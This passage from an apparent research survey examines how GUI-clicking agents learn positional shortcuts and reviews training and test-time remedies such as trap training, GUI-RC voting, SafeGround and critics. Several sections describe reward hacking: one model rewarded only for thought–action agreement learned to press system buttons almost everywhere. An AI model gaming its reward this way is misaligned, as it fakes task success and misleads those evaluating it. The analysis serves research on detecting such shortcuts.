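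According to *GUI-G²* (2025), GUI-G1 counters this exploit by combining rewards for hits and overlap with one that adapts to the size of the predicted rectangle. Here, researchers identified the exploit directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. But correcting an exploit of rectangle size does not necessarily affect a habit of clicking in one place. UI-R1 and GUI-R1 output a point, so they have no rectangle to inflate, but they can still earn their reward by clicking in a habitual place.

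Reinforcement learning can also fail to remove a shortcut the agent has already learned. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives no training signal when all the attempts in a group earn the same reward. If an agent clicks the top right corner in all eight of its attempts to close a pop-up, it learns nothing from them, even if the button has moved and every click misses.

If one attempt in a group of eight hits the moved button, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38, so training could start to move the agent away from the corner. But an agent that clicks outside the corner in only 2% of its attempts will do so at least once in only about 15% of groups, and that click still has to land on the button.

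Rewarding more kinds of successful click has not been shown to solve this problem. Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train a grounding model on pages from Gitea, rewarding either clicks inside the target's rectangle, as is usual, or any click with the intended outcome. They tested it on 1,841 items whose page layouts did not appear in the 1,745 training items. The differences in accuracy between the two rewards were small and reversed from one random seed to another, and they concluded that the rectangle reward's errors average out. They did not measure whether the model returned to habitual positions.

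### Training agents to stop

Hu and colleagues, whose traps hide or alter part of a phone screen or change the goal, developed a training method for cases where the usual action no longer makes sense. Preference training on text instructions had helped little with pop-ups, but this method uses the altered screens directly to target the habit of acting without evidence.

In the first stage, Qwen3-VL-8B learns from 4,000 ordinary steps and 1,947 traps, each with a written thought and an action. Some traps cover an element with a mask, while others fill in the area to match its surroundings, so the model can't learn to go back whenever it sees a mask.

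The second stage uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first, which makes up 85% of the total, compares the model's action with the correct one. The second checks whether the action fits the written thought, using a simple rule that looks for words such as "type", "scroll" and "click". For instance, it penalises a model that writes that it will go back and then types text.

System buttons, the correct response to every trap, leave little room for partial credit, so all eight answers in a group often earn nearly the same reward. During ordinary GRPO training, the share of answers with an advantage close to zero rose from 14% to 48%. The guided advantage estimator deals with this by adding two imaginary answers to each group, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1:

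advantage = (reward − μ) / σ^p

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the extended group. The exponent p ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 and is higher when the rewards are similar. With the researchers' settings, if all eight attempts fail, each gets an advantage of about −0.38 instead of zero, and if all eight succeed, each gets about +0.38. If two of the eight succeed, those two each get +1.34 and the failures each get −0.58.

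This would give an agent that always clicks the corner a negative signal when the button has moved, but a positive one when the button is in its usual place. If the button is in its usual place on 80% of pop-ups and the model treats all pop-ups alike, the average signal is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.38 = +0.23. The estimator restores a signal, but on average that signal strengthens the habit because the training data is still one-sided.

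The table shows the share of steps that each version got right.

| Training | Traps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no additional training | 13.88% | 60.38% |
| First stage | 71.20% | 60.59% |
| Both stages, ordinary GRPO | 78.29% | 64.36% |
| Both stages, guided advantage estimator | 80.21% | 65.62% |
| Both stages, rewarded only for matching its thoughts | 77.40% | 5.66% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, which gives the model traps with their answers. The new estimator adds 1.92 points on traps, or 13 of the 677 test items.

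The last row shows how a reward can create a shortcut. When the reward depended only on whether actions matched thoughts, the model chose the right type of action on 98.23% of traps but on only 5.97% of ordinary steps. It had presumably learned to press a system button almost everywhere, since writing "go back" and then going back always earns the reward. If tested only on traps, this model would look almost as faithful as the best one.

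The full method avoids that extreme, but a milder form of the habit may remain. When Hu and colleagues trained on AITZ and tested on AndroidControl, success on traps rose from 16.76% to 51.74%, while success on ordinary steps fell from 61.53% to 50.67%. When they trained on AndroidControl and tested on AITZ, success on traps rose from 7.54% to 76.73%, while success on ordinary steps fell from 53.27% to 35.10%. The agent may have pressed system buttons on unfamiliar screens when it should have continued, but other errors could also explain the drop on ordinary steps.

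This method comes closest, of those described here, to measuring shortcut use, because a trap tests whether an agent acts without the evidence it needs. However, the evaluation doesn't record whether wrong clicks land in the target's usual place. The other measure of faithfulness, agreement between thoughts and actions, uses the same word rule as the reward, so a higher score on it is hard to interpret.

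### An experiment with balanced positions

None of these methods changes only where each kind of element appears in the training data. Doing so would directly test whether the habit comes from elements appearing mostly in certain positions. GUI-Perturbed's unsuccessful training on altered pages does not replace this test, because it made small adjustments to an agent already trained on GUIs.

SeeClick's base model, Qwen-VL-Chat, would be a suitable starting point. Researchers could load the saved web pages in a browser, change their layout rules and record the elements' new positions. They would divide the screen into a 16-cell grid and spread each kind of element evenly across the cells, keeping the instructions, icons and sizes unchanged.

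In the worked example with 80% of close buttons in the top right, suppose the other 20% are spread evenly over the remaining 15 cells. The position then has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, compared with 4 bits when all 16 cells are equally likely. The word "close" provides about 2.5 bits of information about the position in the skewed dataset and none in the uniform one. A model that ignored the screen could pick the correct cell 80% of the time with the skewed dataset but only 6.25% with the uniform one.

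Five versions of the model would separate the main explanations.

| Training data | Close buttons in the usual cell | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| No GUI pre-training | None seen | Whether the base model already has the habit |
| Original pages | 80% | The effect of ordinary GUI pre-training |
| Restyled pages, positions kept | 80% | Whether editing the pages has an effect of its own |
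| Restyled pages, partly balanced | 40% | How many exceptions the model needs |
| Restyled pages, fully balanced | 6.25% | Whether removing the regularity removes the habit |

Training the last four with three random seeds each would take twelve runs. At the speed of SeeClick's pre-training, one machine with eight A100 GPUs could complete them in about two weeks.

The test would use pop-ups whose layouts appear in none of the training sets. Each pop-up would come in two versions, one with the close button in its usual corner and one with the button elsewhere and that corner empty. The researchers would record how often the model clicks the button in each version and, when it misses a moved button, how often it clicks the usual corner instead. They would also ask the model to click a different element on the same screens, to measure how often it clicks that corner for unrelated reasons.

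If ordinary pre-training causes the habit, models trained on the original pages should often click the old corner when the button has moved, and models trained on balanced pages should rarely do so. If both groups miss the moved button equally often but seldom click the old corner, poor vision is a better explanation. If both groups often click the old corner, the habit must come from something other than the button positions in the GUI data, such as the base model's earlier training.

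The researchers could also use the same models to test the claim about faithfulness, by adding pop-ups that the user's goal requires the agent to accept. If the models trained on the original pages and those trained on the balanced pages both did better than the base model on these pop-ups and on ordinary ones, GUI pre-training would have improved faithfulness even without the positional regularity.

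Balanced training may also lower accuracy when a cross is too small or blurred to see, because the model hasn't learned which corner is usual. Testing it on some pop-ups with barely visible crosses in the usual corner would show how large this loss is.

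## Reducing shortcuts when the agent runs

Developers who can't retrain a model can still run it several times, show it only part of the screen, or check a click before carrying it out. These methods leave the weights unchanged, so the model keeps any shortcut it has learned, and they can at most prevent that shortcut from determining the click. Researchers have tested them mainly on open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary grounding benchmarks, where scores can rise either because the model locates targets more precisely or because it relies less on shortcuts.

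### Cropping and choosing again

In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first examined why TianXi-Action-7B, a GUI-trained model, misses targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. They divided a screenshot into a grid, masked a random set of cells, recorded the model's prediction and repeated this 300 times. The resulting map shows where the predictions cluster.

They used these maps to sort 50 errors. In 27, similar regions or misleading wording drew the model away from the target, which they call ambiguity bias. In 10, the model identified the target but its prediction was systematically offset, which they call precision bias. In 7, the model didn't recognise the target, and the other 6 fitted no category. Because the sample is small, the true share of ambiguity bias could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%.

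A default click in an empty corner differs from both biases because it is usually too far from the target to be an offset, and no similar element has attracted it. The maps could still reveal such a habit, because the predicted clicks would stay in the corner even when a mask covered that area. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their errors this way.

One proposed explanation for ambiguity bias is the way models write numbers. If the correct coordinate is 789, then 801 is only 12 pixels away but differs in all three digits, while 189 is 600 pixels away and differs in only one. This could explain why some clicks land far from the target, but not why they land on elements that resemble it.

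BAMI has a remedy for each bias:

- Coarse-to-fine focus crops the screenshot around the first prediction, to between 50% and 70% of its size, and runs the model again.
- Candidate selection masks the predicted rectangle and asks for another prediction. A second model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, then chooses among the two or three candidates.

| TianXi-Action-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Accuracy |
|---|---|
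| One prediction | 51.9% |
| With coarse-to-fine focus | 55.2% |
| With candidate selection | 54.3% |
| With both | 57.8% |

The focus step makes clicks more precise, but it crops around the model's initial click, as Tao and colleagues' method does, so it can't correct a habitual click far from the target. Candidate selection could correct one if the mask makes the model choose a different spot. Zhang and colleagues say that masking ensures separate candidates, but in *Agent-ScanKit*, UI-TARS-1.5-7B usually clicked the same spot after a block covered the target. BAMI uses a block of about that size for models that output points, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so a strong habit could fill the candidate list with nearly identical clicks.

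The gains were also much larger on high-resolution screens. BAMI raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 40.8% to 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only from 86.4% to 86.5% on ScreenSpot-v2. OS-Atlas-7B gained 22.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 1.0 point on ScreenSpot-v2. This suggests that BAMI mainly helps with small targets on crowded screens. These results don't show whether the models rely less on the targets' usual positions, since nobody moved the targets.

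Part of the improvement comes from the second model's knowledge. With Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash as the selector, TianXi reached 55.3%, almost the same as with the focus step alone. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B selector reached 56.2%, but it was trained on 128,487 examples, so only the grounding model needed no training. The first box was correct in 92% of those examples, and the trained selector chose the second box only 9.7% of the time. The selector would therefore need strong evidence to reject a habitual first click.

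A second model can also bring in its own positional priors. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) trains a model that proposes clicks and a critic that judges them. It prompts the proposer to use layout conventions such as "submit buttons are often at the bottom center/right of forms". This helps on ordinary forms but encourages guesses that fail when a designer moves the button.

Lin and colleagues' method, Re-Prefill, has the model process the screenshot twice before it writes anything, and needs no second model. After the first pass, Re-Prefill finds the image patches that received the most attention and adds them to the input for the second. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 65.8% to 70.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and three other models by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The second pass may help the model choose the right element if that element is among those patches, but if a learned shortcut directs most of the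 attention to an empty corner, the method will emphasise that corner.

### Voting over several predictions

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) present GUI-RC in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*. The method samples 64 answers to the same question from the model at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some variation. Each pixel gets one vote for every predicted rectangle that contains it, and the click goes to the centre of the largest area with the most votes. If the model outputs points instead of rectangles, GUI-RC first draws a 50-pixel square around each one.

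Suppose a close button covers the area from (600, 300) to (640, 340), and a model makes eight predictions. Three hit the button, at (610, 312), (622, 318) and (615, 330), and a fourth just misses at (644, 325). The other four are scattered across the screen. The squares around the first four overlap between x = 619 and 635 and between y = 305 and 337, so that area gets the most votes, with four. GUI-RC clicks the center of that area, (627, 321), and hits the button, although only three of the eight predictions did.

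Now suppose the model tends to close pop-ups in the top right corner, and all eight predictions fall within three pixels of (950, 40), where there is nothing. The corner gets eight votes, twice as many as the right answer got in the first case, so GUI-RC clicks the wrong place.

This second case is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues tried random sampling instead of masking, the sampled rectangles overlapped almost completely, because the most likely token was far more probable than the second. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that GUI-RC can hardly correct predictions that match no element, which would include a default click on an empty spot.

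Voting can change which element the model chooses when the model is undecided. The usual alternative, greedy decoding, always writes the most probable next digit. Suppose the target is around x = 600, and the model gives the first digit a probability of 0.3 for 5, 0.3 for 6 and 0.4 for 2. Greedy decoding writes 2, which leads to another button. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so about 53% of samples start with 5 or 6 and 47% with 2, and the target will tend to win the vote.

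The table compares greedy decoding with voting on ScreenSpot-v2. The last column belongs to a separate method that changes the weights.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Voting (GUI-RC) | Further training (GUI-RCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.11% | 82.63% | 85.14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.48% | 88.52% | 88.92% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 80.82% | 83.57% | not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90.17% | 91.12% | 90.96% |

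The 83.57% score after voting listed for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the paper's abstract is actually the score of OS-Atlas. Voting helped models that output rectangles more than those that output points. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B first marked a whole contact card, and voting narrowed this to the "Contact Sales" button, where its predictions overlapped. In another, voting moved the answer from one shopping offer to the correct one beside it.

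### Rewarding agreement

GUI-RCPO, the reinforcement learning variant, turns the votes into a reward and updates the model. A prediction earns more when its rectangle covers pixels with many votes:

reward = average votes inside the rectangle / highest number of votes anywhere

Du and colleagues trained on the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-v2 without its answers, so ScreenSpot-Pro is the fairer test. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose from 20.18% to 24.67% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 19.80% to 25.93% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Agreement among a model's predictions was evidently a useful guide to the right answer on many of these screens.

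Training with this reward would strengthen a habitual click, whereas voting alone would only fail to correct it. Suppose seven of eight predictions share the same rectangle in the empty corner and one finds the moved button. The seven each earn a reward of 1, and the correct one earns 1/7. GRPO, the training algorithm, then gives the correct prediction an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. A reward for hitting the target would reverse the signs.

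### Using disagreement as a warning

*SafeGround* uses the spread of ten sampled predictions to decide whether to click. The agent clicks if the spread is below a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a stronger model. With Gemini 3 Pro as the stronger model, the system built on Holo1.5-7B reached 58.66% on part of ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 52.41% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.28% for Gemini alone.

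The researchers used examples with known answers to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the share of wrong clicks among accepted clicks would stay below a chosen limit. In the best result, that limit was 34%, far too high for payments or deletions. Stricter limits were often unattainable because some wrong clicks had as little spread as correct ones. For example, eight identical clicks in an empty corner would look nearly certain. The guarantee also assumes that new screens resemble the calibration examples, and a redesign that moves the close button breaks that assumption.

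### Changing the input before a click

Before each click, developers could run tests that change the instruction or the screenshot to see what the agent's answer depends on. Sampling the same input repeatedly can't show this.

A simple proposal is to give the agent a second instruction that names a different element on the same screen. For example, an agent that clicks the top right corner to close a pop-up could be told to click the search bar instead. If it clicks the corner again, that would suggest that the pop-up triggers the click whatever the instruction. But if the word "close" triggers the click, the agent would pass this check because the second instruction doesn't contain that word. Keeping the original instruction and replacing the screenshot with a blank one would catch that case.

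Researchers already use related comparisons to reduce hallucinations in general multimodal models. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes methods that run a model on the real input and on a degraded version, then subtract the token scores for the degraded version from those for the real input. The degraded version may contain a noisy image or a misleading addition to the prompt.

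Applying this to clicks is again a proposal, but it could cancel a positional prior. Suppose a model gives the corner a probability of 0.6 and the moved button 0.3, while on a blank screen it gives those positions 0.8 and 0.01. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, which gives 0.75 for the corner and 30 for the button, so the model would click the button. However, the subtraction also penalises a correct click in the usual corner and can favour a very improbable position. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes a safeguard that first discards candidates with low probability on the original input. The safeguard would also discard the moved button if the positional prior had left it almost no probability.

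Researchers have tested the other kind of change, shifting or cropping the screenshot, on GUI clicks. *MVP* found that adding a 28-pixel border moved GTA1-7B's click by 193 pixels on average on ScreenSpot-Pro. The MVP method crops and enlarges regions that receive high attention, predicts a click in each, maps the predictions back to the original screen and clicks the centre of the largest cluster. This raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7%. Picking one of the predictions at random gave 55.7%, so about half the gain came from the new views and the rest from clustering.

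Better training can reduce some of these changes in position. In *VISTA* (2026), training on several crops of the same screen reduced how often predictions flipped between crops from 8.31% to 5.80%. The test used 250 training examples, so the rates may differ on new screens.

Cropping can expose an agent's habit of clicking at fixed relative coordinates. Suppose an agent always clicks (0.95, 0.05), which is pixel (1824, 54) on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. In a 1,280 by 720 crop from the middle of that screen, the same relative position maps back to (1536, 216), about 330 pixels away. MVP's clustering might therefore reject some default clicks, though nobody has measured this.

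Cropping the screenshot is a weak test for an agent that always clicks the top-right corner, because a crop that contains the original click keeps it near the corner. A better test would add a wide blank margin above and to the right of the screenshot. An agent that located a button would still click it, while one that always clicks the image's corner would click the margin. Neither test catches an agent that clicks the corner of a pop-up, because that corner moves with the rest of the screenshot.

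### Asking what lies under the point

The most direct way to catch a click on an empty corner is to check what is there before the agent clicks. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) marks the planned click on the screenshot and has a second model identify the target and its neighbours. The critic then predicts what the click will do and compares that with the user's goal. Where an accessibility tree or a list of available actions exists, it could be used to identify the target and its neighbours without another model call.

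Such a judge doesn't always beat a simple vote. In *MVP*'s tests, an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B choosing among marked points from GTA1-7B reached 60.5% and a trained version 62.8%, compared with 61.7% for clustering. With points from Qwen3-VL-8B, even the trained judge scored slightly below clustering. *LookAgain* (2026), whose agent can confirm a location or report failure, found that having a critic select a location was less effective than repeatedly looking at the location and revising it. These tests used ordinary targets. Noticing that a corner is empty should be easier than choosing between two similar icons, but the judge could still miss a tiny cross.

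### Extra calls and false alarms

The table counts model calls per click, and a single prediction takes one call. Drawing several samples from an unchanged screenshot takes less compute than separate runs because the model can process the image once and reuse the result.

| Method | Model calls per click | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-RC | 64 samples | Tested for accuracy |
| SafeGround | 10 samples, plus a stronger model if uncertain | Tested for accuracy and error control |
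| BAMI | 4 to 6 predictions, plus at least 2 selections | Tested for accuracy |
| MVP | 3 or 5 predictions | Tested for accuracy |
| Different instruction or blank screenshot | 2 | Proposal |
| Wide blank margin | 2 | Proposal |
| Critic that examines the point | 2 | Published design |

A warning from one of these checks doesn't always mean that the click is wrong. Suppose an agent clicks the same corner of every pop-up whatever the instruction, and the close button is in that corner in 800 of 1,000 pop-ups. Comparing its answers to two instructions would flag all 1,000 clicks, although 800 are correct. Blocking every flagged click would stop the agent from closing any of the pop-ups. A reliable check of the element under the click point would flag only the 200 wrong clicks.

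Developers could therefore compare instructions on a sample of screens before deployment to learn whether an agent has the habit. During use, they could check the element at the point where the agent intends to click. This would add one call per click, so a task with 20 clicks would need 20 extra calls, compared with 1,280 samples for GUI-RC. If the check finds nothing at that point, the agent needs another way to proceed, such as searching the rest of the screen or asking the user, because running the same model on the same screenshot would probably produce the same click.
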